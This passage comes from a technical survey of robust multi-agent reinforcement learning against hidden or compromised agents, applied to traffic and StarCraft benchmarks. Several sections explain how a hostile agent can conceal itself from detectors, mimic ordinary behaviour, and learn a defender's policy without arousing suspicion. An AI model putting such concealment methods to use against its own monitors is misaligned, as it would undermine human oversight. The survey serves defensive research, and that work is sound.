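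$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{j\ne i}}Q_i(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\Big]$$

where agent $i$'s next action comes from its own policy and the minimum runs over the next actions of everybody else.

Finding that minimum exactly is impractical when actions are continuous. M3DDPG starts from the actions that the other agents' policies would choose and moves each one a single step in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s value fastest:

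$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_i$$

This requires only one extra gradient calculation. If the defender loses 4 points for each additional m/s² of another car's acceleration, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the algorithm raises that car's acceleration by 0.4 m/s². Too small a step leaves the defender unprepared for strong attacks, while too large a step makes the approximation unreliable and can prevent learning. The search is also local, so if hard acceleration and hard braking by the other car would both be dangerous, one step explores only the direction that looks worse from the current action.

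The 2019 paper reports that M3DDPG significantly outperformed existing methods in four games that mixed cooperation and competition. However, the equation treats all the other agents as hostile at once. At an intersection with four other cars, the defender would prepare for a joint attack by all four, although most drivers are harmless. Keeping $\alpha$ small makes the method less pessimistic by limiting how far the others can depart from normal behaviour, but the calculation includes no estimate of the actual threat.

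### Acting on a belief about who is hostile

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this pessimism by treating whether each teammate is hostile as uncertain. In a *Bayesian game*, each player has a private characteristic, called a type, and the other players know only how probable each type is. Here an agent has type 0 if it cooperates with the team and type 1 if an adversary controls it. Types are assigned at random at the start of each episode and stay fixed until it ends. The method allows one adversary per episode, which can take any action and tries to minimise the team's reward. The other agents cannot see its type or its policy.

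The defenders could choose one policy for the whole episode using only the initial probabilities $p(\theta)$, where $\theta$ lists everybody's type:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big]$$

$V_\theta$ is the team's expected return and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy. Li and colleagues call a solution that uses $p(\theta)$ *ex ante* robust, and argue that most earlier methods for teams sought this kind of solution. Their method replaces $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta\mid H)$, the probability of $\theta$ given an agent's history $H$ of observations and actions, which makes a solution *ex interim* robust. The agent can cooperate fully at first, then stop relying on a teammate that behaves strangely.

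Defenders A and B from the alternating-training example show the advantage. Each collides on 2% of trips against one adversary and 20% against the other, so any fixed mixture averages 11% when both adversaries are equally likely. A defender that identified the adversary correctly nine times out of ten before choosing between A and B would average

$$0.9\times2\%+0.1\times20\%=3.8\%$$

If it identified the adversary no better than chance, it would be back at 11%.

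Li and colleagues prove that the belief-based policy eventually does at least as well as the fixed compromise against a worst-case adversary. The proof requires a finite number of types, each with an initial probability above zero, and beliefs that follow the rules of probability exactly. It also assumes unlimited time for the belief to converge on the truth. A car may have only a few seconds at a junction, so it may crash before it has enough evidence.

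The defenders cannot calculate exact beliefs about who the adversary is because they do not know the other agents' policies, so a neural network learns to estimate these beliefs. During training, the simulator provides the adversary's identity as a label, and the network learns to predict it from an agent's own history. The agent's policy receives the prediction as an extra input. The adversary learns faster than the defenders, so it stays close to a best response to their slowly changing policies.

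The tests used a simple matrix game, a foraging game with four agents, and a StarCraft battle. The paper mentions traffic lights only as a future application. Once each team was trained and frozen, a new adversary learned to attack it through each of its members in turn. The belief-based method, EIR-MAPPO, earned close to the maximum reward in all three games and matched a version that received the true types, the second kind of adversary-aware policy. Across a wider range of attacks, including random teammates and false observations, EIR-MAPPO beat the other methods by an average of about 6% in the two simpler games and 25% in StarCraft.

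In one StarCraft battle, a team used the same method without beliefs. When the adversary moved forward, two damaged units retreated as if a healthy ally had come to cover them. This exposed a third, badly damaged unit, which the enemy destroyed at once. The team with beliefs stayed coordinated under attack. A car in a platoon could make a similar mistake if it pulls out expecting a compromised partner to hold the gap open.

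### When the adversary's objective is unknown

In this game, every adversary has the same objective, minimising the team's reward. Real attackers may have other aims. Suppose the junction example also includes *blockers*, who want to hold up traffic. The defender loses 20 points by yielding to a blocker and nothing by proceeding. Suppose also that the defender believes the other driver has a 10% chance of being hostile. If all hostile drivers want a crash, yielding loses 1 point on average and proceeding loses 5. If they are all blockers, yielding loses 2.9 points on average and proceeding loses nothing. The defender should yield in the first case and proceed in the second, so it needs a belief about the hostile driver's objective as well as the chance of hostility.

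*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models a game in which the defenders do not know which agent is hostile or what it wants. Each agent has a type, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its private reward function. A type 0 agent wants the team to succeed, a type 1 agent wants the team to get as little reward as possible, and the numbers in between represent all other objectives.

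No algorithm can train against a continuous range of objectives one by one, and the defenders never see another agent's reward. They see only what happens to the team. The method, BATPAL, therefore groups adversaries by the damage they do to a *reference policy*, which is a team trained in the ordinary way. If $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's return without an attack, $V_{\min}$ is its return under the worst attack through a given member, and $V$ is its return against the adversary in question, the *severity* of that adversary is

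$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

The range from 0 to 1 is then divided into $K$ equal levels. In one StarCraft battle, Kazari and Dán set $V_{\max}$ to 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ to 4. An adversary that leaves the reference team with 10 points has a severity of 0.47, which puts it in the second of four levels. With five units, four levels and at most one adversary, the continuous range of objectives is reduced to 21 situations.

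Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the reference team without an adversary.
2. Draw one situation at random: either no adversary, or a particular member controlled by an adversary of a particular level.
3. Run episodes with the current team. If there is an adversary, also run it against the reference team to measure its severity.
4. Train a belief network to recognise the situation, and update the team's policy, which receives the belief as an input.
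5. Update the adversary to do more damage to the current team while keeping its severity within its level. If it leaves that range, train it to return.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 keeps the adversaries from converging, which can happen in a RAP population. Adversaries from different levels must leave the reference team with different returns, so they must behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove that any two adversaries differ by at least an amount that depends on the gap between those returns.

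They also prove that a policy prepared for the worst adversary in level $k$ falls short of the best possible response to any adversary in that level by at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

For the StarCraft battle with four levels, the bound is 2.8 points at the lowest level and 11.3 at the highest, where it is no better than the guarantee without levels. The bound also applies to a policy made for one level alone and to fully observed states, but not to a team that has to work out the level during play.

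The experiments used StarCraft, foraging and a game in which particles spread out to cover targets. The next table gives win rates in the battle with five units, where each attack acted through one unit. The three adversaries were new to every method except the informed defender. The full attacker tried only to minimise the team's reward, while the two stealthy attackers also tried to behave normally, the second more than the first.

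| Team | No attack | Full attacker | Stealthy attacker 1 | Stealthy attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (MAPPO) | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| Population (RAP) | 94% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| Belief, one objective (EIR-MAPPO) | 96% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| Told the adversary's type | 100% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

BATPAL was the best of the uninformed methods in 11 of 12 such comparisons across the four main tasks, and with no attacker present it performed at least as well as ordinary training. The loss from being uninformed, shown in the last row, was small against the full attacker but 31 percentage points against the first stealthy one, which suggests that adversaries are most troublesome when they do real damage without standing out.

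EIR-MAPPO did much worse here than in Li and colleagues' own tests. It reached only 20% in this battle, even against the adversary from its own training. The two studies used different battles, so their results do not contradict each other, but near-perfect robustness in one game evidently does not carry over to another.

In the four main tasks, BATPAL beat the other robust methods in only 7 of 12 comparisons against the adversaries that those methods had trained on, although Kazari and Dán claim that it almost always did. Training against a particular adversary still helps when developers can guess which one the policy will face.

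In the same battle, three separate changes each lowered BATPAL's win rate against the full attacker from 72%. It fell to 33% without beliefs, to 42% when the team trained against four fixed adversaries chosen for variety, and to 16% with three severity levels instead of four. In a battle with ten units, however, the number of levels made almost no difference, so developers would have to test the number of levels for each task.

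More surprisingly, giving the team the true victim and severity level instead of an estimate lowered its win rate against the full attacker to 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how harmful an attack is rather than what kind it is. A team that always trains with labels that carry no uncertainty may also learn to rely on them too much when an unfamiliar attack does not fit them.

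This limitation matters in traffic because a driver who causes a 100-point crash on a tenth of trips and a blocker who takes 10 points off every trip lower the average return equally. If they do the same to the reference policy, they belong to the same severity level, even though the right response is to yield to the first and drive on with the second. BATPAL trains against one adversary per level at a time, so it may prepare for only one of them. A traffic version could measure crashes and delay separately and use a grid of levels, but this would require training more adversaries, and BATPAL already took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary team.

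### Preparing for any group of corrupted agents

BATPAL's main results allow only one hostile agent at a time. In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) let an attacker take over any group of up to $k$ of the $n$ agents after training. Their solution is an *adversarially robust Nash equilibrium*, in which agents choose policies that take this possibility into account. They prove that one exists in every general-sum Markov game. Such games can represent the mixed interests of ordinary traffic, whereas Li and colleagues' model and BATPAL both assume a team with a shared reward.

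Nika and colleagues describe a method that uses a model of the game to find the equilibrium. They prove that it converges under standard assumptions but present it as a proof of concept. Their practical algorithm, ART, has each agent learn independently while defenders and attackers adjust in opposite directions. They report that ART made agents more resilient in cooperative games and games with some competition.

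The number of possible groups, including the one with no corrupted agent, is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}$$

A platoon of five cars with up to two corrupted has 16 possible cases: one with no corrupted car, five with one and ten with two. Spreading a million training episodes evenly over them gives 62,500 to each. For 20 cars with up to five corrupted, there are 21,700 cases and only about 46 episodes for each. A neural network can apply some of what it learns from one case to another, but the effect of a corrupted car depends on its position, since a lead car affects every car behind it and the last car has none behind it.

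BATPAL can handle larger groups of corrupted agents by treating each group as one adversary. Preparing for more corrupted agents does not help, however, if too few healthy ones remain to do the job. Kazari and Dán trained a team of ten StarCraft units against groups of three. Against the full attacker, the team won 32% of battles with two units corrupted but none with three, and the other methods also won none with three.

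*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) avoids listing the cases altogether. Its method, MIR3, trains a team without any adversary, but subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t)$$

$I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a car brakes half the time, and does so exactly when the car ahead brakes. Its actions then carry one bit of information about its history, whereas they would carry none if it braked at random. A corrupted agent misleads its teammates through what they observe, so the less their actions depend on their histories, the less it can influence them. This protection does not depend on which agents are corrupted or how many.

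Under certain conditions, the penalised reward is provably a lower bound on an objective that combines clean performance with average worst-case performance over all possible groups. The proof doesn't give a value for $\lambda$, so developers have to find one by experiment. In one StarCraft battle, penalties up to $\lambda=0.0005$ improved robustness and slightly improved clean performance. With larger penalties, the agents used too little of what they saw, and both robustness and clean performance collapsed.

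MIR3 performed better than M3DDPG, ERNIE and two other robust methods in six StarCraft tasks, against adversaries trained to defeat each finished team. In a task where ten simulated robots had to gather in one place, MIR3 added 3% to the training time of MADDPG, while M3DDPG more than tripled it. The policies then ran on ten small wheeled robots in a two-metre-square arena, where MIR3 earned 14% more reward than the best alternative. This test is closer to traffic than StarCraft is, because the robots move through a shared space with imperfect sensors and motors. The comparison did not include any belief-based method. According to the paper, training against worst-case adversaries may work better when there are only a few threats.

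This approach is difficult to apply to driving because a car's history includes red lights and pedestrians as well as hostile drivers, and the penalty discourages reactions to all of them equally. It also discourages yielding when the other car approaches the junction suspiciously, which the belief-based policy needs to do. A version for connected vehicles could penalise only dependence on other cars' messages, so the car could still respond freely to what its own sensors detect.

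## When the adversary is hidden

A defender may have learned a good response to every adversary it trained against and still fail on the road, because it must first recognise whether an adversary is present and which one it is. In training, the adversary is often present in every episode, or the simulator identifies it. On the road, the defender has to infer this from the behaviour of other vehicles, and a hidden adversary has an incentive to avoid revealing itself.

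### How fast suspicion grows

Suppose that 1% of vehicles are hostile. Each time the defender observes another vehicle for a moment, a hostile driver brakes harshly with probability 0.30 and an ordinary driver with probability 0.05. If $b$ is the defender's belief that the driver is hostile, Bayes' rule gives the belief $b'$ after one harsh braking event:

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{0.30}{0.05}$$

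Each event multiplies the odds by 6. They start at 1 to 99, so the belief rises to 5.7% after one event, 26.7% after two and 68.6% after three. A calm observation multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

One event is enough to pass the 2% threshold for yielding in the earlier junction example. But it is weak evidence, as the expected numbers for 10,000 drivers show:

| The defender reacts to | Hostile drivers caught (of 100) | Ordinary drivers suspected (of 9,900) |
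|---|---|---|
| One event in one observation | 30 | 495 |
| Two events in two observations | 9 | 25 |
| Three events in three observations | 3 | 1 |

With so few observations, the defender cannot both catch a fair share of the hostile drivers and avoid suspecting ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but three harsh brakings caused by the same traffic jam are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

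Even a 68.6% belief that the driver is hostile may not be enough for the defender to decide whether to yield. If drivers who want a crash and drivers who want to hold up traffic both brake harshly with probability 0.30, the three braking events don't change the relative odds of these two objectives.

If an adversary brakes like ordinary drivers until the critical moment, harsh braking is equally likely from both kinds of driver before then. Each observation therefore multiplies the odds that the driver is adversarial by 1, and the defender's belief stays at 1% however long it watches. A defender that wrongly keeps assuming that adversaries brake harshly with probability 0.30 does worse. Ten calm observations lower its belief to 0.05%, so it is least suspicious just before the attack.

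### Encounters are short

Some hostile drivers do behave differently, but the encounter ends before the difference adds up. When the driver is hostile, the average gain in log odds per observation is

$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}\approx 0.32$$

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how easily an observer can tell one pattern of behaviour from another. Raising a belief from 1% to 50% takes a gain of 4.6, or about 14 observations. At one observation per second, that is almost twice the average time that cars took to cross the intersection in Lifshits and colleagues' study.

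A detector that waits for harm has an even harder time. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, built a controller called MLAH with one policy for normal conditions, one for attacks, and a "master" that switches between them. The master does not look at the traffic or whatever else the controller observes. It looks at the *advantage*, which in its simplest form is

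$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the return that a policy expects from a given state. If things turn out much worse than expected, the rules of the task have probably changed, and the master can try the other policy. This works without a model of the attack.

The tests used standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, not traffic, and the attacker added random errors to the observations. Havens and colleagues first replaced the master with an oracle that always correctly identified whether an attack was under way. When conditions changed once every 200 steps on average, a single policy earned 47% of the normal return after the attacks stopped, because training under attack had worsened its behaviour in normal conditions. The pair of policies earned 99%. During training, as attacks started and stopped, the single policy earned 24% and the pair earned 55%. Separate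 policies are therefore useful if the system can detect when to switch between them.

A car would need the learned master, but there is less evidence for it. In a pole-balancing run with attacks lasting 5,000 steps, it learned to use one policy during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. Havens and colleagues report this result only as a graph, without an error rate or a measured delay. They acknowledge that the controller has to receive an unexpected reward before it can detect an attack. An attack of 5,000 steps leaves plenty of time for that, and so might a driver who holds up traffic a little at a time. But if the adversary is trying to cause a crash, the controller may not receive an unexpected reward until the crash happens.

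The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter the reward. A car would have to calculate its reward from its own sensor readings, such as the distance to other vehicles, so an attacker who falsified those readings would falsify the reward too.

### Hostile driving that looks ordinary

An adversary can hide more easily when ordinary drivers often cause the same harm by accident. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies this as a game between a player who may be hostile and an opponent who wants to find out. A hostile player has to reach certain winning states, which an *average player*, whose behaviour both sides know, sometimes reaches without trying to. The hostile player tries to win while keeping the KL divergence between its games and the average player's as small as possible, and the opponent chooses actions to make that divergence large.

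Karabag and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium when some policy guarantees a win without revealing with certainty that the player is hostile. They also show how to calculate the equilibrium. In every good hiding policy, the hostile player avoids any action that the average player would never take, because a single one would expose it.

Their mathematics also implies a limit on how well a hostile player can hide. If the average player reaches the winning states with probability $p$, a hostile player that always wins must have a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$. Suppose ordinary drivers cause a crash in 1% of a certain type of encounter. A driver who always causes one has a divergence of at least 4.6, enough on average to raise the belief that the driver is hostile from 1% to 50%, though only after the crash. If ordinary drivers hold up the cars behind them in 20% of such encounters,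 a driver who always does so can have a divergence as low as 1.6, which raises the belief from 1% to only about 5%. By this measure, drivers who want to delay traffic can hide much better than drivers who want to crash.

An adversary can also make itself harder to detect by attacking less often. If a driver causes a crash in 5% of encounters, against the usual 1%, the lower limit on the evidence from each encounter is only 0.04. If the driver stayed close to that limit, the same defender would need about 110 encounters to collect as much evidence as one certain crash provides. A single car will rarely meet the same driver that often, so it would have to pool its observations with other cars.

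The hostile player can do even better if the defender's policy is not the equilibrium one, but it first has to learn that policy without arousing suspicion. Karabag and colleagues show that it can do so from recordings of the defender with ordinary players. Their guarantee requires hundreds of billions of recordings if the equilibrium divergence is 0.5 and the hostile player wants 95% confidence that it will come within 0.1 of the best possible concealment and win 90% of the time. A real attacker might need far fewer, since the formula gives only an upper bound on the number needed. The analysis also assumes that the defender's policy stays fixed and that both players see the full state and each other's past actions, but no driver sees all of this.

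### Drivers who were not in the training set

Learned policies can cope well with a hidden objective if it is one they have practised against. The clearest traffic example comes from Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*. Two cars approach each other on a street so full of parked vehicles that they have to share the middle. Each can continue at 8 m/s, pull over into a gap, or stop where it is, and it decides again every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. While the cars are within 80 m of each other, each earns

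$$r=\frac{(1-c)\,v_{\text{own}}+c\,v_{\text{other}}}{10}$$

per step, where $v$ is speed and $c$ is the car's *cooperativeness*. At $c=0$ the driver cares only about its own progress, and at $c=0.5$ it cares equally about both. A car knows its own $c$ but not the other's.

The training method, DASAC (discrete asymmetric soft actor-critic), uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Only the value network receives the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration, so the policy has to infer the other driver's intentions from how that car moves.

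Killing and colleagues tested each car at six levels of cooperativeness, with 1,000 random starts for each of the 36 pairings. One of the best policies, with cooperativeness set to 0.3, got through 99.5% of the time whatever the other driver's level. Across many saved policies from three training runs, DASAC averaged 99.1% on the study's performance measure, compared with 97.3% for a simpler learning method and 96.4% for a rule that calculates which gap each car can reach. DASAC still scored 99.1% when paired with policies from other training runs, and the results varied less between extreme pairings.

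However, none of these drivers was hostile. Even the most selfish one lost at least 3 points in a collision and gained 8 for getting through. The unfamiliar policies came from the same training method with different random seeds. Killing and colleagues suspect that these policies did well because one car made up for the other's shortcomings, whereas two copies of one policy share the same shortcomings. A hostile driver would try to exploit those shortcomings.

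Another approach is to predict the other driver's hidden state explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) trained one network to infer this state from examples while another learned to drive. They report significantly better results at T-intersections than with earlier methods, but describe recognizing subtle cues that lead to very different outcomes as an open problem.

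This kind of inference, like the belief networks used by Li and colleagues and in BATPAL, depends on the types that the designers supplied. If a type has an initial probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. In the braking example, the defender would find an attacker who never brakes harshly but speeds up to close gaps slightly less suspicious than average.

### Adversaries that adapt to the detector

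A defender can seek evidence by doing something that ordinary and hostile drivers would respond to differently and watching what happens. Researchers call this *active perception*. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it at a simulated military-style checkpoint rather than in traffic. A person starts 12 units away. In each of ten rounds, the guard gives a hand signal, uses a loudspeaker or sets off a flare, and the person either stays put or comes one unit closer.

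The next table shows why the choice of signal matters. The penalties and the behaviour of neutral people come from the study. The last column assumes, for illustration, an adversary that keeps coming 90% of the time.

| Signal | Neutral person keeps coming | Penalty if the person is neutral | Odds of hostility if the person keeps coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 40% | 0.1 | × 2.25 |
| Loudspeaker | 25% | 0.3 | × 3.6 |
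| Flare | 10% | 0.7 | × 9 |

The strongest signal is the most informative and the most unpleasant for an innocent person. The guard's reward combines these penalties with a bonus for being certain, whatever the answer.

Shen and How trained the guard against simulated adversaries that mixed pursuing their goal with imitating neutral people, in varying proportions. They also rewarded the guard for being unpredictable, so it chose signals partly at random. The comparison method planned for uncertainty about the adversary's behaviour but always chose the same signal for the same belief.

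Both guards then faced two *held-out adversaries*, which had played no part in the guards' training. One learned to defeat the guard and could see the guard's current belief. The random guard did slightly better than the predictable one against this adversary. The other adversary followed a simple deceptive rule. After a hand signal or the loudspeaker, it moved forward while the guard's suspicion was low and stopped when suspicion rose. The predictable guard recognised this adversary much less reliably than the random guard did. The paper presents these results as graphs.

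The predictable guard used hand signals at low suspicion and the loudspeaker otherwise, and never used flares. The deceptive adversary always moved forward after a flare, which neutral people do only 10% of the time. Some of the random policy's advantage may therefore come from using the one signal this adversary was not designed to handle, rather than from being unpredictable.

A car could probe another driver by slowing slightly well before a junction and watching for a response. Each probe would take a little time, and one that brought the car closer to a hostile driver could be dangerous. If the car always probed in the same way, an attacker could learn to pass the test.

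### What experience cannot reveal

In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) examine how much of the problem a team can solve through experience if it never identifies the adversary. *Byzantine* agents are compromised team members that continue to act and appear to function.

In their model, a central controller announces an action for every member of a team. An unknown group of compromised members, which stays the same throughout, sees the plan and may replace its own actions. The controller sees the resulting states and rewards, but not who is compromised or what they did. The aim is *security*, meaning the highest return that a policy can guarantee against the worst thing the compromised members could do. If $v^*$ is the best possible guarantee and $W(\pi_k)$ is the guarantee of the policy used in episode $k$, then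 the *security regret* after $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-m_k)+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{D_K}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected return against what the compromised members actually do. The controller can learn about $m_k$ from experience. The *response gap* $D_K$ measures how much worse the attack could have been, and experience need not reveal that.

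Suppose a healthy car has to pass a compromised teammate on the left or the right. The teammate can block only one side, but it has never blocked anything so far, so the healthy car's records are the same whichever side is vulnerable. Whatever rule the healthy car uses to choose a side, in at least one of the two cases it picks the vulnerable side at least half the time, and it doesn't find out until the teammate acts. Sun and Wang prove more generally that for any learning method there is a case where the regret is at least $K/2$ after $K$ episodes, even if the team knows which member is compromised.

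They also give a learning method whose expected security regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

for episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions; the symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its share per episode shrinks towards zero. If the compromised members always do their worst, $D_K$ is zero and the team eventually learns to guarantee nearly the best possible return. It does this without ever finding out who they are. If they hold back, the bound allows the team to remain vulnerable indefinitely.

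The first term is also very large in practice. For two cars with nine possible accelerations each, 1,000 states and 20 steps per episode, the constants from the proof keep the bound from falling below the obvious maximum of $HK$ until about $10^{17}$ episodes have passed. The method also assumes a procedure that solves a difficult planning problem almost exactly in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that this is feasible in reasonable time. Roads have continuous states and no central controller for everyone, so the upper bound is far from a guarantee for traffic. The impossibility result carries over more easily because it needs only one decision and two possible worlds.

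If the compromised members see the plan before they act, the team can do as well as possible with a deterministic policy, but it may need to randomize when those members must commit before seeing the plan. A platoon that broadcasts its plans to all members therefore gives up a possible advantage over a compromised member.

### Comparing actions with predictions

The members of a team can also watch each other's actions for signs of compromise, which may give a warning before anything goes wrong. A simple detector would work as follows:

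1. While the team trains without an adversary, each agent learns to predict its teammates' next actions from its own observations.
2. On the road, it scores each action by its *surprise*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that action.
3. It subtracts the average surprise of normal behaviour and adds the rest to a running total, which never falls below zero.
4. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

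Suppose a healthy car would hold its speed with probability 92% and brake with probability 8%. After step 3, each braking action adds about 2.2 to the score and each step at constant speed removes about 0.2. With a threshold of 6, three brakings in a row set off the alarm. A compromised car that brakes in 8% of steps, the normal share, builds up no score on average, but it can brake when the car behind is closest. To catch this, the predictions must account for the car behind, which some observers may not be able to see.

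A compromised car can also make a normal car look compromised. If the compromised car brakes hard, the car behind it has to brake too, and an observer that sees only the second car will suspect the wrong one. The team could vote on which car is compromised, but the compromised car could cast a false vote.

False alarms become more frequent as more cars watch each other. In a platoon of five cars, each car watches the other four, which makes 20 pairs of observer and observed car. If each pair produces one false alarm an hour, the platoon has one every three minutes on average. If the cars respond by ignoring the suspect's messages and opening larger gaps, the platoon loses the benefits of cooperation even when no car is attacking.

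A detector therefore needs to learn what harm its alarms can do and to train against an attacker that adapts to it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, train such a detector for navigation apps, which attackers can mislead quite easily. They mention a demonstration in which researchers slowly pulled a cart full of phones along a street, causing Google Maps to register a traffic jam and send drivers elsewhere.

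In the simulation, the attacker adds false delays to the reported travel times of roads, and drivers choose their routes partly by these reports. At each step, the detector sees the current reported times and a short history of earlier ones, then decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack permanently, while a false one incurs a fixed penalty. Besides avoiding this penalty, the detector tries to minimise total travel time, which the attacker tries to maximise.

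Eghtesad and colleagues solve the game with *policy-space response oracles*. They begin with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each round, they calculate the best mixture of each side's existing policies, train a new attacker and a new detector against the other side's mixture, and add them to the collection. Old policies are kept, as in a league.

The tests covered two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. The trained detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better on the three networks than the best alternative defence. It also remained effective against two simpler attacks that it had not trained on. According to the results section, the detector limited the deviation in travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38%, but according to the conclusion, it limited the deviation "to" 34%. It is therefore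 unclear whether the detector removed about a third of the added delay or whether trips still took about a third longer.

These results also measure only travel time. A city would want to know how often the detector raised false alarms and how long attacks lasted before it detected them. False alarms were probably easy to avoid here, because the number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05% between runs. Ordinary traffic varies far more than that from day to day.

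Another advantage of the simulated detector is that once it raises an alarm, the navigation service can stop the attack by discarding the suspicious data and falling back on trusted sensors. A car still has to share the road with a hostile driver after correctly identifying one.

### Always driving cautiously

If detection is this unreliable, the defender could treat every other vehicle as a possible adversary. A control barrier function does something similar by checking every action without identifying which vehicles are hostile, but it protects the car only while other vehicles stay within assumed limits. The defender can also be more cautious in general by keeping larger gaps everywhere.

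The cost to traffic can rise steeply. Suppose a car on a side road waits to cross a main road where vehicles pass at random, one every five seconds on average. If it needs a gap of $T$ seconds and $q$ vehicles pass per second, its average wait is

$$\frac{e^{qT}-qT-1}{q}$$

The wait is 2.1 seconds for a four-second gap and 11.8 seconds for an eight-second gap. If cars need eight-second gaps, a new one reaches the side road every ten seconds, and each needs its own gap, the queue keeps growing. Killing and colleagues observed the same tendency on their narrow street, where more cooperative cars took longer to get through.

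An adversary can also exploit caution. In the first example, one harsh braking event raises the belief to 5.7%, so a defender with a 2% threshold yields. A driver who wants the defender out of the way, or wants to hold up the traffic behind it, can therefore do so by looking dangerous for a second, without taking any real risk. None of the experiments on hidden adversaries above measures how much an attacker could gain this way.

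A milder precaution limits both problems. Suppose the car in the junction example can also ease off the accelerator, which costs 0.1 points and halves the risk of a crash. The expected costs of proceeding and yielding stay as they were, so for a belief $b$ the three options compare as follows:

$$\text{proceed: } 50b, \qquad \text{ease off: } 0.1+25b, \qquad \text{yield: } 1$$

Easing off is the best choice for beliefs between 0.4% and 3.6%, which includes the initial 1%, so the defender takes some care even with drivers who have done nothing suspicious. Against adversaries that hide perfectly, easing off has an expected penalty of 3,500 points over 10,000 crossings, compared with 5,000 for always proceeding and 10,000 for always yielding. It reduces the expected number of crashes from 50, if the defender always proceeds, to 25. At a belief of 1%, easing off is worthwhile only if it removes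 at least a fifth of the risk.

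## Testing whether the policy is robust

A defender that drives more carefully when uncertain may be harder to attack, or it may only seem so because it has faced weak attackers. A useful test has to include a search for failures about as thorough as a real attacker's. It also has to detect when a defender avoids collisions by hardly moving.

### The order of the tests

1. Freeze the defender, including any safety filter or detector that will run alongside it, so that every result describes the same policy.
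2. Measure clean performance in ordinary traffic.
3. Run every adversary from training, including earlier versions.
4. Run held-out adversaries. These should include adversaries from other training runs, simple scripted ones, at least one type that training left out, and larger numbers of hostile cars.
5. Train a new adversary against the frozen defender, and report its specification and training budget.
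6. Repeat the tests with the adversary's identity concealed from the defender.

A defender that does well against its training adversaries but badly against held-out ones has overfit to the adversaries it trained with. If a defender does well against the held-out adversaries but loses to a newly trained one, it has a weakness that no earlier adversary exploited. Testers who retrain the defender after seeing these results need new held-out adversaries for the next test.

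The defender can identify the hostile car without a label if that car always comes first in the defender's list of observed vehicles or always starts on the left. To conceal the adversary, testers should pick the hostile car at random, shuffle the list and include episodes with no adversary. They can check the set-up by training a small classifier to find the hostile car from the starting positions. If the classifier does better than chance, those positions reveal which car is hostile. Testers also have to retrain the new adversary under these conditions, because it may learn to exploit the defender's uncertainty about which car is hostile.

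### Reading a table of defenders and adversaries

The table gives illustrative collision rates for two frozen defenders, C and D.

| Test | Defender C | Defender D |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1% | 2% |
| Training adversary that cuts in | 2% | 9% |
| Training adversary that brakes suddenly | 3% | 10% |
| Held-out adversary that boxes the defender in | 5% | 12% |
| New adversary trained against C | 28% | 13% |
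| New adversary trained against D | 7% | 16% |
| Average over the five adversaries | 9% | 12% |
| Worst case | 28% | 16% |

C has the better average, but D does better in the worst case. The average depends heavily on which adversaries the testers include. Adding five near-copies of the car that cuts in would lower C's average from 9% to 5.5% without making C any safer.

Suppose each defender meets its own worst adversary on a share $p$ of trips and ordinary traffic on the rest. C then collides on $(1+27p)\%$ of trips and D on $(2+14p)\%$, so D is safer overall only if $p$ exceeds about 7.7%. Hostile drivers are probably much rarer than that, but an attacker could exploit C's weakness to cause crashes dependably, and the same attack would work on every car that runs C.

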